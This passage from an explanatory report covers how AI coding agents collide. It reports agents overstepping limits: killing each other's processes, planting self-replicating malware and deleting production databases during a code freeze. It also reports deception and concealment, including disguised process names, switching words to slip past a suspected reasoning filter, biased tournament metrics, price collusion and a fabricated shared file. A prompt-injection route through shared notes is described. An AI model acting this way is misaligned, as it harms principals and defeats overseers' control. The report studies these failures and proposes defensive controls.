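Chance could explain much of the small difference between 51% and 56%. The comparison with the January study isn't exact, since agents could now download each other's work. The new evaluation was also stricter when the two changes conflicted, because it used only the first agent's, which lacked the second feature. Access to each other's code also caused a new problem. In 32% of tasks, both agents submitted identical code, typically with only one of the features.

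In the third arrangement, the lead wrote one feature and then combined it with the member's. This produced the best results. In a smaller test, the team completed 31 of 50 tasks with everything in place, but only 15 of 46 without the shared notes and 20 of 48 without the task list, which indicates that the shared written material helped. These gains came from organising the work differently, whereas the researchers told Stanford HAI that agents would need training to collaborate, not just better prompting.

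The team with a lead took longer than one agent doing everything, because the lead typically worked for another two minutes after the member had finished. This arrangement also relied on somebody appointing a lead to combine both features, and developers who don't know about each other's requests have nobody in that role.

### Swarms that built a game

Experiments with two agents can't show how larger groups organise themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic published tests in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum and a repository. Some prompts let the agents form their own teams, while others prescribed the types of team or made one agent the "CEO". The choice of prompt made little difference.

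Anthropic used two measures of coordination. The merge fraction is the share of pull requests that the swarm had merged by the end. Code sharing measures how far agents worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a share *p* of a file, others wrote 1 − *p*. The agent's score is the average of 1 − *p* across its files, with more weight on those where it wrote a larger share:

code sharing = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ *p*

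For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 30% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.25. An agent that wrote all its files alone scores 0. If five agents each wrote a fifth of every file, each would score 0.8. Anthropic reported the score of the median agent in each swarm.

The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and the fraction they merged fell steeply as the swarm grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980. Most were left open, because the requests often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but the median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, combined a high merge fraction with relatively high code sharing.

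A high merge fraction can mean that agents avoided each other's files, and it doesn't rule out semantic conflicts. In 53% of ParallACT's failures on complementary instances, the changes merged, but the two halves used different names, function definitions or data formats.

Low code sharing isn't necessarily a fault, since human developers also divide programs into modules so that they can work separately. Judging whether the agents divided the game well would require testing whether the parts worked together. The finished games are little help in judging this because they were all poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players. Anthropic attributes their poor quality to the models' lack of taste in game design. The experiment shows that models differ in how they organise shared work, but not which approach produces better software.

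In an early version of the experiment, all the agents started at the same time, and 18 of 30 chose the same branch name, `mvp-game-loop`. Adding an identifier to each name would prevent that collision. But the shared name also suggests that many of the agents chose the same first task, and unique branch names could hide the duplicated work until somebody tried to merge it.

### Sharing findings in a vulnerability search

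Agents that search for vulnerabilities depend on each other less, because a vulnerability that one agent misses doesn't break another agent's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents could share findings on a forum, and they reviewed each other's reports. A separate agent decided which vulnerabilities were real and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

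With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). However, the independent agents had to concentrate on each project's core directories, and roughly half of the vulnerabilities the swarm found were outside them. Counting only those in the core directories, the swarm's rate falls to about 4.9 per million, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. This figure may understate the swarm's efficiency, since it includes tokens spent searching other directories.

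Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of results. The independent agents found nine that the swarm missed, using about a quarter as many tokens, so a company might reasonably use both methods. The swarm's agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of weakness, and Anthropic expects such coordination to become the better approach. But the experiment did not include agents that could search anywhere without a forum, so it can't separate the benefit of sharing findings from the benefit of choosing where to look.

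A forum also helps only if agents mention what they know and others take it seriously. Anthropic tested this outside programming by distributing facts among groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts given to every agent favoured the wrong option, and the decisive evidence was known only to individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

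## Experiments with conflicting instructions and scarce capacity

Every task in ParallACT and CooperBench had a solution that satisfied both requests. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which no solution could satisfy all the instructions. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to migrate the same Python backend, one to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, but only one version could replace the original.

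Each copy ran in Claude Code on its own virtual machine, and the backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At the start, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed each episode for four hours.

### How ordinary work came to look like sabotage

Suppose the Rust agent finishes first and puts its version into service. The Go agent then replaces it, as its instructions require. The Rust agent finds its program gone and hasn't been told that anyone else is working on the machine. As with the missing firewall rule discussed earlier, the agent can't tell from the change what caused it, but all the models that Anthropic tested quickly assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them.

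This assumption soon became true, because agents that believed in a saboteur began to sabotage the others. They killed each other's processes with scripts that kept searching for new ones. They also disabled each other's accounts and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware that became more aggressive as the conflict continued.

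Many of the tricks relied on deception. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. A copy of Opus 4.8 gave its process-killing script a harmless-sounding name with a random part that changed at each deployment, making it harder for the other agents to find and stop.

Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. But an agent can do so and still consider using force. One copy of Mythos Preview noted that revoking the others' administrator rights was possible but "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that harm against an endless series of competing deployments that would make the server unusable.

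### Force, passivity, truce and no settlement

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. It did not score how each outcome affected the agents' principals, so the last column below is an inference from the outcome definitions.

| Outcome | What the agents do | Likely result for the three principals |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | One gets the requested migration |
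| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to continue | One gets the requested migration |
| Truce | All agents agree on a resolution, such as standing down | Depends on the agreement |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going on after four hours | The backend could change again at any moment |

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, and Sonnet 5 apparently had the next-highest share. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, with dozens unresolved for each model. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

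The 98% figure reflects only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent first won by locking out the others, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic marks these runs in grey on a chart but does not state how many there were. It says that Mythos-class models often lock out other agents before resolving a conflict productively, and that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. On a live system, even a brief lockout could do lasting damage, for example if it interrupted an agent halfway through a security repair.

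In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents left apologies in commit messages or text files on the shared machine. They removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and admitted that it had behaved badly. The agents needed no special messaging system because they could already write files that the others would read. Learning that the others had different orders helped them. In ParallACT, too, agents did much better once they could read each other's requests.

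### The tournament

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a tournament, comparing how well the application performed in each language and keeping the winner. The Rust agent, which expected Rust to do well, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others. In its reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping", or picking measures because they suited its case. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the codebase and abandoned their principals' instructions.

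*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a critical essay on the experiment, objects that two of the three users did not get what they had asked for because of an agreement they had no part in. For the users, the tournament had much the same result as a lockout, since one migration went ahead and two did not. Although the tournament avoided further sabotage and the losing agents could have told their users honestly what had happened, nobody had authorised the agents to make the decision.

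A performance test may also have had little to do with why each principal wanted a particular language. In the invented figures below, each criterion has a different winner:

| Criterion | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled per second | **9,000** | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Time to build a new version | 6 minutes | **20 seconds** | 40 seconds |
| Employees who can maintain it | 2 | 5 | **14** |

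All three criteria are measurable, and an agent could present any of them as objective. The main decision is which one to use, and that depends on what the company needs. If the principal who asked for TypeScript wanted the web developers to be able to maintain the backend, a speed test would not show whether they could.

No outcome could have satisfied everyone, and four more hours of sabotage would have been worse than a tournament. However, the agents could have been more cautious by restoring the Python version, saving all three migrations on separate branches and asking their principals to choose. This would have delayed the migration but left the decision with people. Anthropic's truce category includes both this kind of stand-down and the tournament, and Anthropic doesn't say how common each was. The 98% is therefore not the share of episodes in which the agents respected their principals'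 authority.

Training agents to hold more firmly to their instructions could make this better or worse. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, that agents which readily drop their own task for one set by a group are more likely to collude on a large scale. But agents trained to resist pressure from others may become too attached to their goals and harder for people to correct. The tournament's losers gave way too easily to serve their principals well, and the agents that fought for four hours should have given way much sooner.

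Agents may also break the agreements they make. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke truces in a simulated vending-machine business while setting a record for the test. That agent was pursuing profit, so it had more to gain from breaking a truce than an agent that only had to migrate a program. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced lying, cartels and threats in a competitive version of the test partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. A company therefore can't assume that a new version of a model will keep truces as well as the previous one did.

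An agent also has to judge whether other agents are telling the truth about their instructions or about having stopped. In the migration experiment, an agent that believed a false promise to stand down could have lost its work again. Anthropic tested a related skill by having an agent choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't warned that any scout might be unreliable, but it could detect the lies by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

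### How similar agents exhaust a shared capacity

Agents with compatible instructions can also get in each other's way when there isn't enough capacity for all of them at once. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents with no other means of coordinating soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Ten such programs could send 2.4 million requests in about two and a quarter hours.

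A simplified model shows why an agent might do this. Suppose ten agents want to run jobs, and each free place goes to whichever request arrives first after the place opens. An agent's share of the places is then roughly its share of all requests:

share of places = the agent's requests per second / everyone's requests per second

| | Total requests per second | Share for agent A | Share for each other agent |
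|---|---|---|---|
| All ten ask once per second | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Only agent A asks 30 times per second | 39 | 77% | 2.6% |
| All ten ask 30 times per second | 300 | 10% | 10% |

Each agent gets more places by asking more often, whatever the others do. Once they all do it, their shares return to their original levels, but the system has to handle 30 times as many requests. If rejecting a request also uses bandwidth, the system accepts fewer jobs than before. Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system could have accepted with fewer requests, so the figure of 117 does not show how much capacity the agents wasted.

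Anthropic treats the flood as an example of copies making similar choices. In a varied group, some agents would probably be patient or slow to find the trick. But Anthropic's published results don't include a mixed group in the same queue, so it is unclear how much of the flood came from the agents' similarity and how much from the incentive to ask more often.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but cautions that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. Two of Anthropic's other experiments support this caution. In one, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered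 their rewards.

In the other game, three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Real customers would have paid more as a result of this cooperation. Together, the two games suggest that communication is not enough to make copies cooperate, that they can sometimes cooperate without it, and that their cooperation may come at the expense of people outside the group.

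A rule built into the system would prevent a flood of requests more dependably. If the system gives every job a numbered place in line, an agent gains nothing by asking again. The system can also limit how many requests each agent may send. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends fixed quotas and waiting times because they don't rely on the agents' restraint. But a limit per credential works poorly when several agents share one, and a principal could get around a limit per session by starting more sessions.

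### The behaviour that inspired the migration experiment

Anthropic says that behaviour it observed in real deployment inspired the migration experiment, but it does not identify the case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its more restricted public version, Fable 5, reports that the model sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Analyses of the model's internal workings indicate that it is aware at the time that such actions are transgressive. If that also applies to fights between agents, correcting the agents' mistaken beliefs about each other may not be enough to stop the fights.

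A closer match is a passage in a Hacker News post from the day Anthropic released the card. The passage, apparently from the card, describes Mythos 5 agents in a "slightly broken scaffold", or harness. Many independent agents killed others they shared resources with, and tried to avoid being killed themselves. They disguised process names, launched decoys and wrote scripts to kill duplicates. Some wrongly concluded that a filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them for using certain keywords, so they switched to other words.

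If the quotation is accurate, these agents, like those in the migration experiment, misread the cause of an interruption and responded with concealment and force. But the passage describes a faulty harness and shared resources, with no sign that anyone had given the agents contradictory instructions. It also concerns Mythos 5, the model with the highest truce rate in August, which is a good reason not to treat the 98% as a general measure of how peacefully the model behaves.

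In a separate investigation of real security incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had shown what the company called recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Claude had also tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. The finding of recklessness suggests that the tendency to put a task above other people's interests also occurs outside the migration experiment, under different circumstances.

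### How far the results apply

Because Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, chance could shift the truce rate for Mythos 5 by only a few percentage points. But every episode used the same basic task, so the results provide little evidence about how the model would behave in other conflicts. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that Anthropic released no formal paper or code, which prevents outsiders from repeating the experiment exactly.

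The agents may also have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5 suspects this at significant rates and does not always say so. Anthropic hasn't reported how often the agents suspected a test in the migration episodes. If they often did, Mythos 5 might make fewer truces in ordinary use.

The essay argues that contradictory tasks and administrator rights rarely occur together in normal use, but it gives no figures. Contradictory tasks occur in practice, as the cases of Strimzi and the Wikipedia bots show. Whether an agent has broad permissions depends more on the deployment. An agent with only AWS's standard permissions for its DevOps agent probably couldn't disable another agent's account, but it could cut that agent off by changing a network route if an operator approved the request.

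Narrower permissions would make lockouts harder but wouldn't resolve the conflict that leads to them. Three agents that could only deploy their own versions could still replace each other's work for four hours. They might do less damage, and more of them might give up. Testing this would require running the same episodes with different levels of access.

The outcome with agents from several vendors is harder to predict. Copies of one model may understand each other's reasoning more easily and agree on a truce, but they may also all choose to attack at the same moment. The three migration agents also had the same kind of task, whereas a security agent and a DevOps agent have different tools and reasons for acting, and one of them may be protecting customers from an immediate danger. In such a conflict, standing down could be the wrong choice, and a tournament would make little sense.

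Companies choosing a product have few other results to consult. Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations in developers' system cards: basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, the competitive business simulation. *Agents of Chaos*, an independent set of case studies, placed agents on an isolated server with email accounts, persistent storage and a private chat service. Its subject is close to Anthropic's, but it does not repeat the migration experiment. Anthropic's results also don't measure how often agents receive incompatible instructions at work, because Anthropic created the conflict in every episode.

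## Incidents in live systems, permissions and attribution

Incident reports come from working systems rather than tests designed to create conflict. Most of the best-known cases involve a single agent with too much access, and there is little public evidence of agents damaging each other's work.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. It separates realised harm, where somebody suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry classes this as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

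Of the 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), 72 caused harm in the wild, most commonly data loss (32 cases). Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, 28 came from vendors' evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns from threat reports. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents, more than any other group.

Many categories in this catalogue describe what an agent did wrong. "Unchecked authority" covers 27 high-impact actions that would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope in a human process. "Wrong target" covers 25 actions on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. A collision between two agents could fall under either category, so these totals don't give a collision rate.

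### One agent with too much access

Four unnamed people told the Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder, that a customer-facing AWS system went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let the Kiro coding agent make changes. Kiro had reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Landymore reports in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* that, according to employees, AWS treated such tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not get the usual approval from a second person.

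Amazon rejected the newspaper's account and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. It called the interruption brief but gave no duration. The newspaper had also reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but Landymore quotes an earlier company statement that "in both instances, this was user error", which suggests that some second event took place.

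In both accounts of the December outage, the main weakness was that the agent's role had more permissions than it should have had. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The same permissions would have allowed it, but an ordinary script would have deleted the environment only if somebody had programmed it to. An agent can choose deletion as a way to fix something else, so a role that was tolerable for a script or a careful engineer may be too broad for an agent. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

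Neither account mentions a second agent, so this outage differs from the AWS DNS failure two months earlier, in which copies of a conventional program interfered with each other. A later series of outages in Amazon's other businesses adds little evidence of such interference. According to IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, an internal briefing note listed generative AI use as a contributing factor, but Amazon said only one of those outages was related to AI.

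A similar deletion occurred at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway, as reported in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to collect their cars.

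The agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task, then found an API token with far wider powers than the task needed, which nobody at the company had known about. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a staging environment, a copy used for testing. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* cautions that the founder's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model's explanation after the event may sound convincing but be wrong. The single API call and the token's authority are firmer evidence and are enough to explain how the deletion was possible.

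Railway's web dashboard already kept deleted data for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API, according to Tom's Hardware.

Separate copies can also contain links to live files. A developer reported on Reddit in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files during the last of 11 repair jobs. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had told the agent to work only on copies. The last job involved clearing out an old test environment with 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location. The clean-up followed these junctions to the live files. It also destroyed the stored data that Git needed to restore the files. The post has since disappeared, so the details are hard to check. The reported damage came from one job, even if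 several ran at once.

The same is apparently true of a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025. According to the registry, it did so during a code freeze and despite repeated instructions not to make changes. People will mostly keep to a freeze they have agreed to, but an agent's permissions should prevent it from making changes during one.

### Why confirmed collisions are rare

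There appears to be no confirmed public case of two agents in a company's production systems undoing or corrupting each other's work. The closest example is the passage, apparently from Anthropic's system card, about Mythos 5 agents that killed each other's processes, but it doesn't describe a customer's deployment. People in the industry still describe such collisions as a future problem. In *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be ‘Very Ugly’* (Alspach, 2026), James Robinson, the chief information security officer of Netskope, imagines every security analyst running several agents. If an employee reports a suspicious email, six agents might respond at once.

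One explanation is that the conditions are new. AWS did not document its DevOps agent's ability to change customers' resources until August 2026, and the agent still needed an operator's approval for each change. Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connected their agents deliberately.

But collisions may also go unreported or unrecognised. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases capture incidents only after the harm becomes public, and that no one collects the subtler failures companies discover internally. A firewall rule that opens and closes a few times may never be classed as an incident. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which collected safety failures from GitHub issues, notes that users frequently leave out the exact prompt. Without the prompts, an outsider can't tell whether two agents had incompatible instructions or one agent made a mistake.

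A company can miss an incident even when it searches its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation sessions for cases where its models had reached real organisations' systems, and reported three. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, in sessions that the first review had omitted. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) concludes that a clean audit is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its records are complete. The lack of confirmed collisions could therefore mean that collisions are rare, or that they are common but few companies can identify them.

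### False information in a shared file

Cases of agents misleading each other through shared resources are better documented publicly. The AI Village is a public experiment run by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. Its agents come from several AI companies and have their own computers and email accounts, but they share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, while four of them were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts.

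Reid and colleagues report that when o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" in the shared file system instead of saying that the list was missing. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents spent four days searching, although people told them repeatedly that there was no list. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. By the time a person stopped the search, each agent had lost more than eight hours.

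Concurrency contributed to this failure, though not through simultaneous writes or stale reads. The list had never existed, and the latest version of the file was as misleading as the first, so locks and version checks would have made no difference. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created a shared file and on what evidence, so that agents can tell what they found from what one of them made up. They also recommend mixing models from different vendors, but the AI Village already did this and the error still spread.

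Agents can communicate unexpectedly through shared services. Anderson recounts that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages through a shared service for software packages. Anderson also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that instances of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. An account name in a repository's history may therefore not reveal which agent made a change.

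### How hostile text can pass between agents

An attacker can use the same route deliberately. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it may mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions for agents into material they are likely to read, such as a bug report, a code comment or the documentation of an outside package.

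Hostile text in a shared repository may spread beyond the first agent that reads it. For example, a coding agent might read a hostile bug report and repeat part of it in a task note. The coding agent has no access to the cloud account, so it can do little harm there. But a DevOps agent that does have access later reads the note, which appears to come from a colleague rather than a stranger, and carries out the request. The attacker has then reached the account without contacting the DevOps agent directly.

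Prompt injection on coding agents is the largest class in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, with 27 incidents, though the catalogue as a whole contains more demonstrations than real harm. There is less evidence about harmful content spreading between agents. In the two-week test behind *Agents of Chaos*, researchers simulated hostile behaviour and saw agents pass potentially destructive instructions to other agents, according to a report reposted by SoylentNews. However, Anderson cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate. Anderson is more concerned about environments that many agents read, such as a company-wide repository, because one harmful passage could affect them all at once.

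A filter may miss hostile text, so a company also has to limit what can happen when an agent follows it. The DevOps agent in the example is a "confused deputy" because it uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The problem is older than language models, but Reid and colleagues consider agents particularly susceptible because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

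Their main recommendation is that an agent should never treat a request from another agent as proof of authorisation. The system should check every privileged action against the principal's current authority, especially after a delay, a retry or a handover. If an agent delegates part of its task, the second agent should receive only the permissions needed for that part. A company also needs to interrupt running sessions when it withdraws a permission. Otherwise, an agent that passed an earlier check could keep changing the network on behalf of somebody who has since left the project.

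Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running unnoticed after their supervisor agent stops. They suggest that shutting down a supervisor should automatically shut down all its sub-agents, with time limits and a cap on the number of sub-agents in case this fails.

### Finding out who made a change, and for whom

Attribution involves finding the session whose action caused an outcome and the principal behind that session. Reid and colleagues explain that finding the session can fail because the records are incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to find in complete records, or because there was no decisive step.

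In this invented example, a shop's checkout page begins to fail. Three agents have made changes in the previous ten minutes. The middle column shows what the company's log contains if all three agents use one account, and the right-hand column shows what else it could contain.

| Time | Log with a shared account | Session, principal and intent |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | `deploy-bot` lowers the database's connection limit | Session 311, database team: reduce load before an upgrade |
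| 14:05 | `deploy-bot` adds four copies of the checkout service | Session 874, shop team: prepare for a sale |
| 14:09 | `deploy-bot` restarts every copy of the service | Session 902, on-call engineer: clear connection errors |

An investigator who saw only the shared account might conclude that one agent was behaving erratically. The fuller record shows that two reasonable changes conflicted, because the new copies needed more database connections just after another team had reduced the limit. The third agent then treated the symptom by restarting all the copies at once, which may have caused a new rush for connections. With better records, an investigator can explain the failure but can't identify a single culprit, because there isn't one. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility in advance to roles, such as the owner of a system, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive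 actor afterwards.

A principal can be hard to identify even when the agent is known. Several people may use the same credential, or one agent may serve several people without recording who requested each task. Shared Kiro Crew, which works for a whole team under its own name, could have this problem if its records name only the crew. An organisation may also give every agent an identity without linking it to an accountable person. Reid and colleagues believe mature standards already exist to close these gaps.

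The report by Reid and colleagues, commissioned by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, advises organisations to include agents in their existing identity and access management systems. It recommends that identities distinguish individual instances, not just products or models. It also recommends that each agent have specified permissions and not use shared credentials or those of its principal. For part of this advice, the report cites Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. If the employees' account of the Kiro outage is accurate, the agent was given its operator's permissions, which this guidance advises against.

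The Australian report presents its controls as optional and doesn't test them. It also refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in 2026 with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but lists it as guidance on single agents. A company could therefore follow such guidance for every agent it runs and still have no rule for handling conflicts between them.

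### Too many requests for one reviewer

Human approval is the usual safeguard when agents have broad permissions, but agents can produce requests faster than people can assess them. If ten agents each ask for approval six times an hour, they produce 60 requests. One person can handle 12 an hour if a careful review takes five minutes, so the company needs five reviewers, or a single reviewer must decide each request in one minute.

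Reid and colleagues describe how review deteriorates under this kind of load. Reviewers begin to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. After repeated requests, they approve by reflex. Over time, they may lose the knowledge needed to notice a mistake. This can happen well before a harmful change gets through, so a lack of incidents doesn't prove the reviews are working.

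The report suggests setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how much time reviewers spend on them and how often they refuse them. If the load is too high, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The system can also approve reversible, low-risk actions automatically. If 48 of the 60 requests in the example were for such actions, the reviewer could handle the remaining 12 within the hour.

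Companies can test whether the process works by inserting requests they know to be bad and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues recommend doing this under the normal workload. It would be sensible to include pairs of requests that are harmless on their own but incompatible. In the checkout example, a reviewer who saw the lower connection limit and the four new copies as separate requests might well have approved both. Listing pending changes by the resource they affect would make such a pair easier to notice, but adding reviewers could make it harder, because the two requests might go to different people.

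### Matching controls to failures

Reid and colleagues recommend many of the controls below, but most of the experimental evidence comes from other researchers and from narrower settings.

| Failure | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows which session made a change | Separate identity for each session | Advised, with no published comparison apparent |
| An agent changes something outside its task | Narrow permissions | Advised, and tried in a demonstration of AWS's agent |
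| An agent reverses a change because its purpose is unknown | Record of intent | Tested indirectly in coding experiments |
| Agents keep reversing each other's changes | Priority rules | Fixed ordering tested on ten pairs of compatible tasks |
| An agent deletes or corrupts data | Rollback | Recovery worked at PocketOS |
| Two tasks cannot both succeed | Named human who decides | Advised, with no published comparison apparent |

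In Takayama's demonstration, the limits on AWS's agent worked as intended but blocked a correct repair to a firewall rule.

The best evidence for recording intent comes from ParallACT, where agents did much better once they could read each other's requests, though other changes to the prompt may have helped. Those agents had the full request, while a log entry might contain a single sentence. A list of past edits without the requests behind them seems to be a poor substitute, since agents that could see such a list overwrote the other agent's work more often.

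Priority rules can resolve a conflict that better information would only explain. If security repairs take precedence over monitoring, port 8080 in the earlier example stays closed and the DevOps agent has to find another way to run its health check. But a low-priority task may never get the access it needs, a problem known as starvation. If a coding session needs the firewall to stay unchanged for 20 minutes and a security session changes it every 15, the coding session will never finish. A company can raise a task's priority the longer it waits, or reserve a time for it, although either rule might delay an urgent repair. A session shouldn't set its own priority, because an agent could describe almost any task as a security fix to finish it sooner.

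Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent uses a simpler rule, a fixed order, but the tested tasks were compatible, so the order only had to prevent errors. No experiment described so far has tested whether agents respect a company's priorities when that means giving up their own task.

Rollback is less dependable when several agents share the data. Suppose one agent corrupts a customer table at 10:05, while another records 40 new orders in the same database by 10:30. Restoring the 10:00 backup repairs the table but erases the orders. To undo only the first agent's changes, the company must know which ones they were and whether the second agent relied on them. Separate agent identities and complete logs therefore help with recovery as well as with assigning responsibility. Backups should also be inaccessible to the agents. PocketOS lost its recent backups along with its database and had to work from a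 three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the rest.

Some conflicts need a person with authority over both tasks. If the security engineer and the on-call engineer can each approve only their own agent's request, the conflict continues between the two engineers. In Anthropic's migration experiment, agents asked for a human to intervene, often after they had done damage. A company can prepare by naming one person for each important resource, such as its owner or a manager above both teams, and telling every agent how to reach them.

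The person also needs enough information to decide, such as a conflict report that includes the other session's intent. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers must be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access and reverse its changes, because otherwise they can approve but not intervene. Companies should decide in advance what happens while agents wait for an answer. The safer default for the port with the public administration page is probably to keep it closed and accept a failed health check. The safer default for a route that carries customer payments may be to restore the last working setting and block further changes until the named person replies.

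## Coordination tools for agents that write code

Several tools try to prevent collisions between coding agents. They can act before an agent starts a task, before it writes to a shared file, or before its work is merged into the main branch. Acting early prevents the most wasted work, but before an agent starts, it is often unclear which files it will change. A check before merging can examine the actual changes, though by then the agents have already done the work.

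### Before work starts: claiming tasks

In the simplest coordination method, each agent announces which task it has taken. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 used this method to write a compiler. Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions produced 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can compile the Linux kernel, but it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one part of the job.

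Each agent worked on a private copy of the repository. To claim a task, it added a text file such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, pushed the result and removed its claim. The agents had no planner and no other way to communicate. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that the agents could usually resolve them.

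Claiming tasks worked well while there were many separate ones. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test, and later a different small open-source program to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other agents' changes. Stricter claims would have prevented the overwriting but left 15 of the 16 agents with nothing to do.

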